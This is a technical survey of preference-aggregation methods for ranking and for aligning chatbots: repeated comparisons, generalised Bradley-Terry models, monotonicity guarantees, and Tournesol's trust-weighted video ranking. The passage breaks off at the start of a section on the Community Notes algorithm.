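If a person answers the same question many times, the share of times they pick A reveals how strongly they prefer it, in units of their own noise. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, work out how many repeats are enough. Their method uses the identity

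utility gap = (1/η) × [(p − (1 − p)) + (p² − (1 − p)²)/2 + (p³ − (1 − p)³)/3 + …],

where p is the person's chance of picking A. The chance that someone picks A three times in a row is p³, so the share of people who do so estimates the average of p³ directly. Each further repeat makes one more term available, and nobody has to estimate any individual's p.

It takes three answers per person to tell the 80/20 population from its mirror image. With two answers, 31% of people pick A twice and 31% pick B twice in both populations. With three, 24% of the 80/20 population pick B every time and 19% pick A every time, and these figures are reversed in the mirror image. The third answer therefore shows which option has the higher average utility.

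Let Δ be the smallest difference in average utility that the ranking must detect. Aiyer and Shao prove that the number of repeats has to grow in proportion to log(1/Δ), and that this is enough. The obvious method, which estimates each person's utility gap within its allowed range and averages the results, can need about 1/Δ² repeats. Its estimates are systematically too small for people with the strongest preferences, and asking more people doesn't correct this.

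Their method with the fewest comparisons has each person answer the same comparison a random number of times, and gives the later answers more weight to compensate. In simulations, it used an average of 1 to 2.24 comparisons per person for each pair, though a few people had to answer many more times.

The logarithm comes with a large constant when raters are very consistent. With ten answers per person, the first ten terms give B a lead of 0.16 in the 80/20 example, but the true lead is 0.52. The method also assumes that η is known and the same for everyone, and that each repeat is independent of the last. Someone who remembers their first answer and repeats it would appear to have an extremely strong preference.

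Existing data rarely contain such repeats. Aiyer and Shao note that in a January 2024 dataset from a public site for comparing chatbots, 90,000 users had cast 240,000 votes, an average of fewer than three each. Their experiments used artificial populations, one of them based on votes from that site, so they do not show how real people answer when asked the same question repeatedly.

### Using who gave each answer

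*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* tries two ways of using rater information to train one chatbot for everybody. The first needs only pairs of comparisons that the same person made. A model learns from these how much people's preferences vary on each pair of answers. If m is the average utility gap and V its variance across people, the share who pick the first answer is approximately

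σ(m) + σ''(m)V/2,

where σ'' is the second derivative of the logistic function. Direct preference optimisation uses only the first term. The correction helps when tastes vary moderately, but it can't solve the 80/20 example. At m = 0 the second term vanishes, so the formula fits the 50–50 split perfectly with A and B tied.

The second method has one rater of every type judge every pair and keeps only the pairs on which they all agree. Suppose there are K equally common types and the raters answer independently. Because σ(x)/σ(−x) = e^x, the chance that they all pick A divided by the chance that they all pick B is e^(K × average utility gap). The average gap is therefore exactly the log of the odds among unanimous panels, divided by K.

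Using only unanimous panels discards a great deal of data. In the 80/20 example, a panel would have four raters who prefer A by 0.5 and one who prefers B by 4.58. Unanimous panels would favour B by 13 to 1, which correctly gives B an average lead of 0.52, but only about 2% of panels would be unanimous. With more than three types, any loss that trains the chatbot directly and reaches the right answer must provably discard every case of disagreement. Training a separate reward model for each type and averaging the results would use all the data, but it takes more computation and storage.

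The researchers tested the second method on Llama-3-8B, a small open model, with three artificial types of rater who preferred long, short and medium-length conversations. The reward model's agreement with the true average rose from 89.6% to 93.9%, and the agreement of a chatbot trained by direct preference optimisation rose from 67.4% to 71.7%. But the researchers kept drawing new answers from the three types until the types agreed on each pair, so the second method used many more answers than the ordinary one.

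### Timing the answer

People tend to decide faster when their preference is stronger. Echenique and colleagues use this to recover average utility from one anonymous choice per person and the time it took. They use the drift-diffusion model, a standard account of decisions in psychology. A person's accumulated evidence follows a random walk that drifts towards the preferred option at speed v, equal to the utility gap. The person chooses once the evidence reaches a boundary at +b or −b. If we ignore the time taken, the probability of picking the first option is σ(2bv), which is the BT formula.

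Under this model, the 20% in the 80/20 example answer in less than half the time the 80% take, on average, so quick answers lean towards B. The method codes each choice as +1 or −1 and multiplies it by a weight that is large for very quick answers and close to zero for slow ones. The weights are derived so that the average result equals the average utility gap, whatever the spread of preferences. If the model is correct and rewards are linear in known features, the distortion falls to 1, which means the rule finds the best option given enough data.

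They tested this on 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller sum of money now and $10 later. The target was the average of separate BT fits to each person's choices. With 5,000 choices, the timed method scored 0.998 on a measure that equals 1 when a method's feature weights point the same way as the target's. The ordinary BT fit levelled off at about 0.993, which left little room for improvement. The test also involved only two features, the amount and the delay, which are far simpler than the features of a chatbot's answers.

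The method assumes that everyone has the same boundary b, so that a quick answer means the same thing from every rater. If boundaries differ, a hasty person with a mild preference would count as someone with a strong one, and the researchers' estimate of b approaches that of the least cautious raters. Reading time is another difficulty, because chatbot answers can take minutes to read. The researchers show how to subtract a delay that is the same for everyone, but not one that varies unpredictably from rater to rater. Standard preference datasets for language models do not yet record response times, so nobody can use them to check how much these problems matter.

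## Graded comparisons and the generalised Bradley-Terry family

Repeated questions and response times are indirect ways to learn how strongly a person prefers an option. A developer can also ask directly, by letting raters answer "slightly better", "much better" or "no preference".

### Ties and degrees of preference

The smallest addition is a tie. An analyst can count each tie as half a win for both options and keep the ordinary BT formula, but that formula can't predict how often people will have no preference. Rao and Kupper proposed in 1967 that a rater only notices a lead larger than some threshold τ:

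P(i preferred) = σ(s_i − s_j − τ), P(j preferred) = σ(s_j − s_i − τ),

and the rest of the probability goes to a tie. With τ = 0.5, raters call equally good options a tie 24% of the time. In Davidson's model of 1970, the probability of a tie is a constant ν times √(P(i preferred) × P(j preferred)). If an analyst discards the ties, the remaining comparisons follow the BT formula exactly in Davidson's model, but not in Rao and Kupper's.

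*Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) uses data from 303 students in Vienna who said where they would rather spend a semester abroad. Between London and Paris, 186 chose London, 91 chose Paris and 26 had no preference. Splitting the ties gave London an estimated 66% chance of being preferred. A threshold model gave London 61%, Paris 28% and a tie 11%. Both methods ranked the six universities in the same order, though Cattelan warns that the rankings can differ when ties are common.

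Longer scales work similarly. *Bradley-Terry-Luce models with an ordered response* (1986) extended the model to ordered answers about strength of preference, with ties as a special case. Agresti (1992), in *Analysis of Ordinal Paired Comparison Data*, analysed 30 secretaries' comparisons of five typewriter ribbons on a seven-point scale, from a strong preference for one ribbon to a strong preference for the other. One of his models adds more thresholds to Rao and Kupper's. The other, which is Davidson's model when there are only three possible answers, multiplies the odds by the same factor for each extra degree of strength. Under this model, the odds that a mild preference between the best and worst ribbons favoured the best one were 3.4 to 1. They were 3.4 squared, or about 11.5 to 1, for a moderate preference and 38.9 to 1 for a strong one.

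### The root law

*Generalized Bradley-Terry Models for Score Estimation from Paired Comparisons* (Fageot, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2023) extends this second kind of model to almost any set of numerical answers. Let r_ab be a rater's answer about options a and b, which is positive when the rater prefers a, with r_ba = −r_ab. (The paper's prose reverses this convention at one point, but its formulas follow it.) Let θ_a be option a's score and θ_ab = θ_a − θ_b.

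The analyst first chooses a root law f, which is the distribution of answers that raters would give about two equally good options. It should be symmetric around zero. When the scores differ, the model multiplies the probability of each answer r by e^(rθ_ab) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

p(r | θ_ab) = f(r) e^(rθ_ab) / ∫ f(t) e^(tθ_ab) dt.

A lead for a therefore shifts probability from lower answers to higher ones, and a larger lead shifts it further. The integral must be finite for every θ_ab, which rules out root laws with heavy tails. Its logarithm is the cumulant-generating function,

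Φ(θ) = log ∫ f(t) e^(tθ) dt.

When the gap is θ, the first derivative, Φ′(θ), is the mean answer under the model, and the second derivative, Φ″(θ), is the variance of the answers.

| Root law | Possible answers | Φ(θ) | Expected answer Φ′(θ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half on −1, half on 1 | −1 or 1 | log cosh θ | tanh θ |
| Uniform | Anything from −1 to 1 | log(sinh θ / θ) | coth θ − 1/θ |
| Bell curve with variance v | Any number | vθ²/2 | vθ |

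The first row is the BT model with scores on half the usual scale. If θ is the gap between the two scores, a wins with probability e^θ / (e^θ + e^(−θ)) = σ(2θ), so a gap of 0.5 here means the same as a gap of 1 in the ordinary formula. The uniform root law needs no such conversion, because the probability that a rater puts a ahead by any margin is exactly σ(θ_ab). Allowing the answers −1, 0 and 1 gives Davidson's model. Rao and Kupper's model is not in the family.

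If raters behave as the uniform model assumes, asking for the margin as well as the winner gives more information about θ. The statistical information in a graded answer is Φ″(θ), compared with σ(θ)(1 − σ(θ)) for the winner alone. One graded answer therefore gives as much information as 1.3 ungraded ones when the options are equally good (θ = 0), and as much as about six when θ = 5. This helps with the problem from the previous section, where the logistic curve was too flat to distinguish strong preferences from very strong ones.

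A scale with enough discrete steps gives most of the benefit of a continuous slider. In simulations by Fageot and colleagues with 500 options, the error fell towards the error for continuous answers as the number of steps increased. The simulated answers came from the model itself, so the test doesn't show whether real people can use so many steps. The video platform Tournesol uses a scale with 21 steps.

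### Fitting the scores

To keep the scores finite, Fageot and colleagues add a Gaussian prior, which assumes before seeing any answers that scores follow a bell curve around zero. Write λ for the weight of this prior, equal to 1 divided by the variance of the bell curve. The best scores minimise

L = (λ/2) Σ_a θ_a² + Σ [Φ(θ_ab) − r_ab θ_ab],

where the second sum counts each comparison once. At the minimum, every option satisfies

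λθ_a = Σ_b [r_ab − Φ′(θ_ab)].

An option's score is therefore proportional to how far its actual answers exceed the expected ones. This is the earlier condition that actual wins equal expected wins, with graded answers in place of wins and a small correction for the prior.

Suppose a rater makes a single comparison, with r = 0.5, and the analyst uses the uniform root law with λ = 0.02. The two scores are then equal and opposite, so if the gap is g, they are g/2 and −g/2. The balance becomes

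0.01g + coth g − 1/g = 0.5,

which gives g ≈ 1.71. Other answers give these gaps:

| Answer r | Score gap | Modelled chance that a is rated better next time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 68% |
| 0.5 | 1.71 | 85% |
| 0.75 | 3.49 | 97% |
| 0.9 | 6.18 | 99.8% |
| 1 | 10.0 | 99.995% |

The gap grows much faster near the end of the scale. Raising the answer from 0 to 0.5 adds 1.71 to the gap, and raising it from 0.5 to 1 adds 8.3. Under a uniform root law, the average answer comes close to 1 only when the options are very far apart, so an answer of 1 leads to a very large fitted difference.

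An answer in a's favour can also reduce a's lead. If the same rater compares the pair again and answers 0.3, the gap falls from 1.71 to 1.31, because 0.3 is below the answer of about 0.48 implied by the first gap. "No preference" likewise pulls two scores together, so it differs from abstaining.

### Guarantees for the rater

For any root law in the family, there is exactly one best set of scores. Φ″ is a variance, so it is positive and Φ curves upwards everywhere. The term r_ab θ_ab is linear and adds no curvature. The prior adds upward curvature in every direction, so the whole loss has a single lowest point. A rater's scores therefore depend only on their answers and the analyst's settings, not on where the search began or the order in which the answers arrived.

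The scores are also monotone: if a rater changes an answer in a's favour, a's score rises. Here is a short proof, based on an argument in Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues (2025), in *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment*. Suppose r_ab rises slightly, and let x_c be the rate at which each option c's score changes. Differentiating the balance equation gives

λx_c + Σ_d Φ″(θ_cd)(x_c − x_d) = k_c,

where k_c is 1 for a, −1 for b and 0 for every other option. Adding these equations together shows that the changes sum to zero. They can't all be zero, so the option whose score rises fastest has a positive x_c. For that option, the first term on the left is positive and none of the others is negative, so k_c must be positive too. Only a has a positive k_c, so a's score rises, and it rises faster than any other option's. The same argument in reverse shows that b's score falls fastest. A large change is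 a series of small ones, so the result holds for large changes as well.

The scores of other items can move too. Suppose a rater has compared A with B and B with C, answering 0.5 in favour of the first each time. With the settings above, the scores of A, B and C are 1.63, 0 and −1.63. If the rater raises the answer for A over B to 0.75, the scores become 2.70, −0.56 and −2.14. C falls almost as much as B because C's only comparison is with B, and that answer still places it somewhat below B.

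Monotonicity means that a rater never harms an option by reporting a stronger preference for it. It also means that a rater can always help an option by exaggerating that preference.

Lipschitz resilience limits how much exaggeration or error can achieve. Fageot and colleagues prove that if R is the largest possible answer, then adding, removing or changing one comparison moves the whole list of scores by a distance of at most

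4√2 × R/λ.

Distance here means the square root of the sum of the squared changes. One altered comparison changes the slope of the loss by at most 2R for each of the two options involved, or 2√2 × R in total. The loss is curved enough that a change in slope moves its minimum by at most 2/λ times the size of that change.

The motivation for this guarantee is that misclicks are very common online. The guarantee fails if answers have no upper limit. With a Gaussian root law of variance 1 and λ = 0.02, a rater who types 500 instead of 5 raises the gap from about 5 to about 495.

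The limit can be very loose. In the worked example with the uniform root law, it is about 283, although reversing the single answer from −1 to 1 moves the scores by a distance of only 14. Raising λ to 1 lowers the limit to 5.7, but it also shrinks the gap for r = 0.5 from 1.71 to 0.61, so a rater who has made few comparisons has less effect on their own scores. The limit applies to each comparison separately, so someone who alters a hundred comparisons can move the scores up to a hundred times as far. Limiting one person's influence on a shared ranking therefore requires another rule.

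### Whose "much better"?

Everything so far assumes that an answer of 0.5 always means the same thing, which is plausible for one person on one day but less so for different people. Cattelan describes research on taste tests and cigarette brands in which researchers noted that people may use only some of the answers on a scale. If one rater never goes beyond 0.5 and another uses 1 for the same opinion, the fit in the example gives the second rater a gap nearly six times as large.

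When an analyst pools all raters' answers into one fit and the raters compare every pair equally often, the fitted scores rank options by their average graded answer, as Agresti showed for his version of the model. The proof is the same as for Borda's rule, with graded answers in place of wins.

Return to the 55–45 population, in which the ordinary BT model ranks B first, and suppose the raters answer as follows:

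| | 55% of raters | 45% of raters |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 0.8 | −0.3 |
| A against C | 0.9 | −0.2 |
| B against C | 0.1 | 0.1 |

A's average answers against its two opponents now add up to 0.71 and B's to −0.21, so A comes first. This reflects that the majority cares much more about A than the minority does. But if the 45% answer −1 whenever A appears, A's total falls to 0.035 and B's rises to 0.11, so B comes first again. The 45% may have exaggerated on purpose, or they may just tend to use the ends of a scale. Either way, asking for the margin gives more influence to people who answer emphatically, instead of counting everyone's preference the same.

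Analysts can partly correct for differences in how people use the scale. Cattelan describes models that sort people into groups, each with its own thresholds, or let the thresholds depend on a person's characteristics. These models need more answers from each person. Analysts also can't use them to tell whether someone who gives only mild answers is cautious with the scale or has mild preferences, which is the familiar problem of comparing the intensity of preferences between people.

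Even within one group, the scores for these words are uncertain. Agresti first assumed that mild, moderate and strong preferences were evenly spaced, at 1, 2 and 3. When he estimated the spacing from the data instead, he got 1.93, 2.32 and 3, which puts a mild preference much closer to a strong one. The two versions fitted about equally well, so the secretaries' answers were not enough to determine the score for "mild".

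### Options that nobody has compared

The basic generalised model gives each option a separate score, and an option that nobody has compared gets a score of zero. Because all the scores sum to zero, this treats the option as average and ranks it above every option with a negative score. This is unhelpful for a platform with far more videos than its users can compare, and useless for a chatbot, which keeps producing new answers.

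The usual solution is to calculate scores from features, as reward models do. *Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models* (Fageot, Blanchard and colleagues, 2025) shows, with two options and a linear reward, that this can destroy monotonicity. Suppose one answer contains one joke, another contains two, and a third contains none but has some other feature. A rater says that the answer with one joke is much better than the answer with two. Fitting the model to this comparison gives jokes a negative weight, which lowers the score of the answer the rater preferred. With the uniform root law, r = 1 and λ = 0.02, the answer with one joke scores −7.1 and the one with two scores −14.1. The third answer, which the rater never saw, stays at zero and ranks first.

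The rater might dislike jokes, in which case this ranking is right. But they might also think that one joke is ideal, which a linear model cannot represent. Fageot, Blanchard and colleagues worry that people who see their favourite fall after they praise it will start answering tactically instead of honestly.

### When chatbots learn to avoid the preferred answer

Bareilles and colleagues found the same problem in language models. They trained six small Llama models (1 to 8 billion parameters) on a public set of comparisons using direct preference optimisation. When they checked the scores after each training step, the chosen answer's score had sometimes fallen and the rejected answer's had sometimes risen. Two research groups had already reported in 2024 that training on a comparison can make a model less likely to produce the preferred answer. When the probabilities of both answers fall,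 other answers must become more likely, including ones that no rater has approved.

What these methods do preserve, under certain conditions, is the direction of the gap. Bareilles and colleagues prove that adding a comparison in which y beats z, with a small enough weight, increases y's score relative to z's. Let ∇s_y be the list of rates at which y's score responds to each of the model's parameters, and let H be the matrix that describes the curvature of the loss. The two changes are then proportional to

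gap between y and z: (∇s_y − ∇s_z)ᵀ H⁻¹ (∇s_y − ∇s_z)

y's own score: ∇s_yᵀ H⁻¹ (∇s_y − ∇s_z).

The first expression has the same vector on both sides, so it is positive whenever the loss curves upwards in every direction and the two answers respond differently to the parameters. The second can be negative even under those conditions. After a single small training step on one comparison, H drops out, and y's score rises only if ∇s_y · ∇s_y is larger than ∇s_y · ∇s_z. In the example with jokes, the first product is 1 and the second is 2, so the preferred answer's score falls. Similarly worded answers presumably often respond to the parameters in similar ways, which would make such failures easy to produce.

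The theorem about the gap applies to a model that has reached a well-defined minimum, and large networks may stop training before that point. The theorem also doesn't cover some training losses. For example, IPO, a variant of direct preference optimisation, trains the gap towards exactly 1, so an extra win can reduce a gap that is already larger than 1.

Bareilles and colleagues also give a condition that would guarantee that the preferred answer's score rises. Roughly, a push on any answer must affect that answer at least as much as it affects any other. The number of possible answers grows exponentially with their length, so the researchers think it highly unlikely that any language model trained on comparisons keeps this guarantee. Their experiments do not measure how often failures remain after full training, or how much those failures change a chatbot's final answers.

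### Models that keep the guarantee

It is possible to score unseen options without losing monotonicity. One method keeps a free score for each option and adds a penalty of

(w_ab/2)(θ_a − θ_b)²

for every pair of options, where w_ab is larger when the two are more alike. If nobody has compared C and it resembles only A, then C's score is w/(w + λ) times A's. With λ = 0.02, a similarity of 0.02 gives C half of A's score and a similarity of 0.18 gives it nine tenths. The proof of monotonicity still works, because the penalty only adds w_cd(x_c − x_d) to the left-hand side of the equation, and for the fastest-rising option such terms are never negative.

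A second method sorts options into categories that do not overlap. For example, a video's score could be its channel's score plus an adjustment for the video itself, so that a new video starts with its channel's score. Fageot, Blanchard and colleagues prove that this method is also monotone. If a rater compares two videos from the same channel, the channel's score cancels out, and the answer affects only the two adjustments. A comparison between channels changes the scores of other videos on both channels, so opinions about a creator's earlier videos can raise or lower the score of a new one.

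Both methods belong to a larger class that the researchers call linear models with diffusion embeddings. In these models, the effect of a comparison spreads between related options as heat spreads through a material. Comparing an option can affect related options, but never more than it affects the option itself.

Monotonicity is guaranteed when videos are classified by channel alone or by topic alone, but it can fail when both classifications are used at once. In the researchers' counterexample with five options, strengthening a preference for one option over another slightly lowers the preferred option's score. They also drew features at random and found that monotonicity usually failed when there were many more options than features, which is normal for a reward model.

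A developer can restore the guarantee for a given set of comparisons by giving each option its own free score and giving the features a small enough weight relative to that score. But reducing this weight also limits what the model can infer about options that nobody has compared. In simulations, adding categories greatly reduced the number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy, but the researchers generated the scores from the same categories that the model used. On a real platform, the reduction would depend on how similar the videos on a channel are.

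## From personal scores to a shared video ranking: Tournesol

Tournesol is a volunteer project that ranks YouTube videos by how widely its contributors think YouTube should recommend them. A contributor picks two videos and moves a slider towards the one they think deserves the larger audience. They can also compare the videos on optional criteria such as reliability, and the platform calculates separate scores for each criterion. Tournesol's browser extension adds the top videos to YouTube's home page, even for people without an account.

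Lê Nguyên Hoang, one of Tournesol's founders, says in VentureBeat's *Researchers turn to crowdsourcing for better YouTube recommendations* that he became worried about recommendation algorithms and troll campaigns while making science videos for YouTube. He and a few friends spent a year building the platform in their spare time. An early outside post, *Tournesol, YouTube and AI Risk*, describes the aim as collecting expert judgements. Because anyone can now open an account, much of the algorithm deals with how far to trust strangers.

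YouTube fills a person's home page based on what that person has done on the site, according to The Brussels Times' *YouTube accused in EU of having 'manipulative' homepage*. Clicks are plentiful and effortless, but a click doesn't mean that the viewer approves. People told Mozilla Foundation researchers that they watched videos they did not want YouTube to recommend in future, including "guilty pleasures", clickbait and videos they had opened by accident. Atlantico's *X vous montre l'inverse de ce que vous aimez* (2026) similarly criticizes social media feeds for treating an outraged reaction as a sign of agreement.

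A Tournesol comparison records what someone thinks other people should see. It takes more effort than a click, so influence shifts from people who watch a lot of videos to the much smaller number who are willing to compare them.

Solidago, the software that turns these comparisons into a ranking, works in six steps. It gives each contributor a trust score, converts trust into voting rights on each video, fits each contributor's personal scores, puts those scores on a common scale, combines them into one score per video, and converts the result for display. *Tournesol* (2022, revised September 2024) describes these steps. The platform's first algorithm, described in *Tournesol* (2021), found the personal and shared scores together by minimising a single loss function, which made it harder to see which decisions gave influence to whom.

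### Trust and fake accounts

One person can open a thousand accounts, so Tournesol can't count all accounts equally. Trust starts with contributors whose email addresses belong to domains that the developers judge hard to fake, for instance a university's. It then spreads to the people those contributors vouch for, and from them to others. Contributor u's trust is

T_u = min(1, P_u + 0.8 × Σ_v T_v × V_vu / (5 + V_v)).

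Here P_u is 0.8 for someone with a recognised email domain and 0 for everyone else. V_vu is 1 if contributor v vouches for u and 0 otherwise, and V_v is the number of people v vouches for. The 5 acts as five extra vouches that go to nobody, so a person who knows only one other contributor does not pass most of their trust to that contributor.

Suppose a contributor with a university address, for whom no one has vouched, vouches for one friend who uses a free email service. The contributor's trust is 0.8 and the friend's is 0.8 × 0.8/6, or about 0.11. The friend would need eight such vouches to be trusted as much as the people vouching for them.

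A ring of fake accounts gains no trust by vouching for itself if none of its members has a recognised address and no one outside the ring vouches for them. Vouches pass on at most 80% of the vouchers' trust in total, so the ring's total trust can be no more than 0.8 times itself, which means it must be zero. An attacker with one recognised address can build up a total of at most 0.8/(1 − 0.8) = 4 units of trust, however many accounts they open.

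This step raises the influence of people at recognised institutions and of people who know them. Newcomers with a free email address and no contacts on the platform lose influence, even if they are honest. A community whose members all trust one another also starts at zero if none of them has a recognised address or a vouch from outside.

### Voting rights

Honest newcomers would have no say at all if voting rights were equal to trust. Solidago therefore raises the least trusted contributors on each video to a common minimum. It sets this minimum as high as it can, up to a full voting right, provided that the extra rights it creates on that video add up to no more than

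2 + 0.1 × (total trust of the people who rated the video).

If 30 people with a trust of 0.8 each have rated a video, their total trust is 24 and the limit is 4.4. Ten newcomers with no trust would then get 0.44 of a voting right each, and a thousand would get 0.0044 each. If a video's only raters are two newcomers, each gets a full voting right. Untrusted contributors therefore have the most influence on videos that few others have rated.

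Contributors can keep their judgements private, but a private judgement counts half as much as a public one, presumably in part because other people can examine public judgements for signs of manipulation. This gives less influence to people who stay private because publishing their opinions would be risky, such as someone whose employer or family would object to the videos they recommend.

### Putting personal scores on a common scale

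In the third step, Solidago fits a generalised Bradley-Terry model to each contributor's slider answers, as described in the previous section. Each fit uses only that person's answers, so no one can alter another contributor's personal scores. Contributors influence only the videos they have compared, so the most active people influence the largest part of the ranking.

Different people's scores aren't directly comparable. A model fitted to one person's comparisons gives scores that average zero, so someone who has compared only excellent documentaries will have a negative score for some of them. Other people habitually push the slider to its ends. Solidago corrects for both by multiplying each person's scores by one number and adding another, using the videos that person shares with other contributors.

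Suppose a newcomer's personal scores for two videos are 6 and 2, and the people who set the scale typically score the same videos 2 and 1. The newcomer's gap is four times as large, so Solidago multiplies their scores by a quarter to get 1.5 and 0.5, then adds 0.5 to get 2 and 1. It applies the same corrections to all the newcomer's other scores. In practice, it estimates the multiplier and the amount to add from many videos and many other people, using methods that limit the effect of any one of them.

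The 100 most active of the sufficiently trusted users set the scale. Solidago first adjusts their scores to one another, then adjusts everyone else's scores to theirs. These users do not choose which videos other people like, but the spread of their scores determines how large everyone else's likes and dislikes appear. If a contributor has no videos in common with them, Solidago has nothing to calibrate that person's scores against.

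The correction stops people from gaining influence by exaggerating all their answers. But if the newcomer really cared four times as much about the difference between the two videos, the correction would remove that too. The data do not show whether the newcomer exaggerated or cared more, and the same is true whenever we compare the strength of different people's preferences.

Solidago's scores also need a zero point. People mostly compare videos they thought worth watching, so the developers presume that rated videos are better than the average YouTube video. They shift the scale until only about 15% of contributors' scores are below zero. This helps any video that people compare, since a lukewarm opinion then usually counts as mild support.

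### A 20% quantile in place of an average

Each video now has a set of comparable scores from different people, and the fifth step combines them with a 20% quantile. This is the level with a fifth of the voting rights below it and four fifths above. Ignoring for now an adjustment that matters when few people have rated a video, here is how the rule treats a divisive video and a mildly popular one:

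| Scores from contributors | Mean | Median | 20% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 from 70%, −1 from 30% | 1.1 | 2 | −1 |
| 0.5 from everybody | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The divisive video ranks higher by the mean and by the median but lower by the 20% quantile, because the person a fifth of the way up from the bottom dislikes it. If the share who dislike it fell from 30% to 19%, its quantile score would jump from −1 to +2.

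A single contributor gains little by exaggerating. If one of the 30% changes their score from −1 to −10, or one of the 70% changes theirs from 2 to 10, the quantile stays the same, but the mean would change.

When few people have rated a video, its score stays close to zero. Let A be the total voting rights of the people who score the video above its shared score z, and B the total for those who score it below z. Then, roughly,

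z = 0.1 × (A/4 − B).

The factor of 4 comes from the quantile, since four people above it balance one person below. Adding one person with a full voting right therefore lowers a video's score by at most 0.1 if they score it lower than the others do, and raises it by at most 0.025 if they score it higher. The formula stops applying when z reaches a score that a contributor gave, and z then stays at that score.

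If ten people with full voting rights rate each of the two videos in the table, the divisive video gets 0.1 × (7/4 − 3) = −0.125 and the mildly popular one gets 0.1 × 10/4 = 0.25. With the same proportions, the mildly popular video reaches 0.5 with 20 raters, and the divisive one falls to −1 with 80. A few enthusiasts therefore can't put an obscure video at the top of the ranking.

### The displayed score

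The last step turns z into a number between −100 and 100 with the formula 100 × z/√(1 + z²). A score of 0.25 appears as 24, 1 as 71 and 2 as 89. The order of the videos stays the same, but large differences between the best videos are hard to see in the displayed scores.

Tournesol recommends a video only if its displayed score is high enough. In August 2023, a forum user, Jakylla (2023), passed on the developers' announcement that a video would now start at 0 and need a score of 20 to be recommended, which would take at least three contributors. Jakylla noticed that the scores shifted but the order of the videos stayed about the same.

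The figure of three fits a median, under which each supporter can raise the score by the full 0.1. Two supporters then produce 0.2, which appears as 19.6, just below the threshold. The two voting rights available to untrusted accounts on any video are therefore not quite enough. Under the 20% quantile, each supporter adds only 0.025, so at least nine are needed.

### Should a fifth of the raters be able to block a video?

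Caution makes sense because recommendations reach people who did not ask for them. Recommending a video with dangerous medical advice may do more harm than leaving out a good video, which people can still find on YouTube. If a quarter of the contributors object to a video that the rest enjoyed, they may have noticed an error that the others missed. The quantile also stops a majority from using the list to promote attacks on a minority, if the minority holds more than a fifth of the voting rights on the video. Divisive videos already do well on platforms that rank by clicks, so a list that favours agreement offers something different. The developers report that changing the quantile moved polarising videos down Tournesol's ranking.

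But the rule gives the same power to any group of that size, whatever its reasons. People who reject climate science could block an accurate explanation of it, and supporters of a politician could block a well-researched video about a scandal. The objectors need only a fifth of the voting rights on one video, not a fifth of the public, and people who dislike a video's message may be especially keen to rate it.

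A minority can block videos under this rule, but it can't promote them. Suppose 30% of contributors score a video at 2 because it explains a benefit they badly need, and the other 70% score it at 0.1 because it has nothing to do with them. The quantile is 0.1, so the video loses to one that everybody scores at 0.5, even though its mean score of 0.67 is higher. Under the same rule, the poorer students in the earlier Pell Grant example could stop the chatbot from giving an answer that harmed them, but couldn't get it to mention the grant.

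The quantile also makes it easier for fake accounts to sink a video. Suppose five people with a trust of 0.8 have rated a video and all like it. With no one else involved, Solidago raises them to full voting rights and the score is 0.125. Now a large number of untrusted accounts rate the video badly. Together they can hold up to 2.4 voting rights, and the five genuine raters fall back to 0.8 each, so the score becomes

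0.1 × (4/4 − 2.4) = −0.14.

Untrusted accounts can hold more than a fifth of the voting rights until the genuine raters' trust adds up to more than 13.3, which takes 17 people with a trust of 0.8 each. But these accounts have much less power to promote a video. If no one else has rated it, their two voting rights raise its score to only 0.05, which is displayed as 5.

These weaknesses follow from the decision to treat a wrong recommendation as worse than a missed one. That decision seems reasonable for a single list offered to everyone, and a cutoff of a fifth gives small minorities much less power than ranking by the bottom 1% of opinion, as in the jailbreak experiment described earlier. It is harder to defend on subjects where an organised minority rejects good evidence, which are often where a trustworthy list would be most useful.

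### Simulations and the platform in use

The developers also tested Solidago on simulated contributors and report that it withstood even a majority of untrustworthy ones. The protection presumably comes from the trust step, which works only if honest contributors seldom vouch for dishonest ones. The listed settings for these simulations use a median, under which attackers need half of the voting rights on a video to control its score. The present rule, the 20% quantile, lets them force a video's score down with far fewer, so the results do not show how well it resists such an attack.

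In September 2024, Tournesol had over 10,000 users, who had made 190,000 comparisons of 35,000 videos, or about 19 comparisons per user. The average video had appeared in about 11 comparisons but had fewer than 11 raters, because one person often compares the same video several times. Most videos therefore probably had well under the 17 trusted raters needed to keep untrusted accounts below a fifth of the voting rights.

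Even a highly ranked video's score can depend on a few dozen people. An undated post on a user-run forum, *Tournesol (English)*, describes a video with a score of 37, based on 136 comparisons by 47 contributors. It ranked 209th out of 11,683 English-language videos, in the top 2%.

The developers suspect that the contributors have large biases as a group. One likely source is the founders' audience. According to Polytechnique Insights' *Lê Nguyên Hoang*, the project's president also runs Science4All, a YouTube channel with more than 220,000 subscribers. Its viewers presumably like science videos more than most people do. None of the six steps corrects for these biases. Trust based on email domains may even make them worse, if recognised addresses are most common among academics and their friends.

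The project was still active in 2026. Its developers updated the browser extension on 7 May, when it had 1,707 users on Firefox. They still use it to invite people to compare videos they have just watched, and to tell them that the research needs "a very large panel of citizens".

Recent research by people connected with the project tries to make better use of judgments from a small number of contributors. One example is the channel-based scoring of new videos by Fageot and colleagues, described in the previous section. In *The Benefits of Diversity*, Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026) propose collecting ordinary ratings as well as comparisons. They point out that rating a climate denialist's video as harmful is easy, while deciding which of two good videos about climate change deserves more viewers is harder but more informative.

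They treat a rating as a comparison with an imaginary video whose score, θ_0, marks the neutral point. The generalised Bradley-Terry model then applies as before, with θ_a − θ_0 as the score gap and a separate root law for ratings. They estimate θ_0 together with the other scores. Raising a video's rating never lowers its score relative to θ_0, and Lipschitz resilience also holds for ratings on a bounded scale.

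In their simulations on artificial data, combining ratings and comparisons was more accurate than using either alone with the same budget. This held only when the order of the best items mattered most and the system chose those items for comparison.

On a platform like Tournesol, ratings would give more influence to people who are willing to rate a video with one click but not to compare two. They could also provide evidence about where to set the zero point of the scores, which currently depends on the assumption that rated videos are better than average.

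### Community Notes

Community Notes, which began on Twitter (now X), is also meant to find broad agreement among volunteers. Contributors write short notes that correct or add context to posts, and other contributors rate whether each note is helpful. In a conversation archived on SayIt, Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, says that YouTube, Facebook and Threads now show such notes too.

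The core of the published algorithm on X predicts person u's rating of note n as

μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n.

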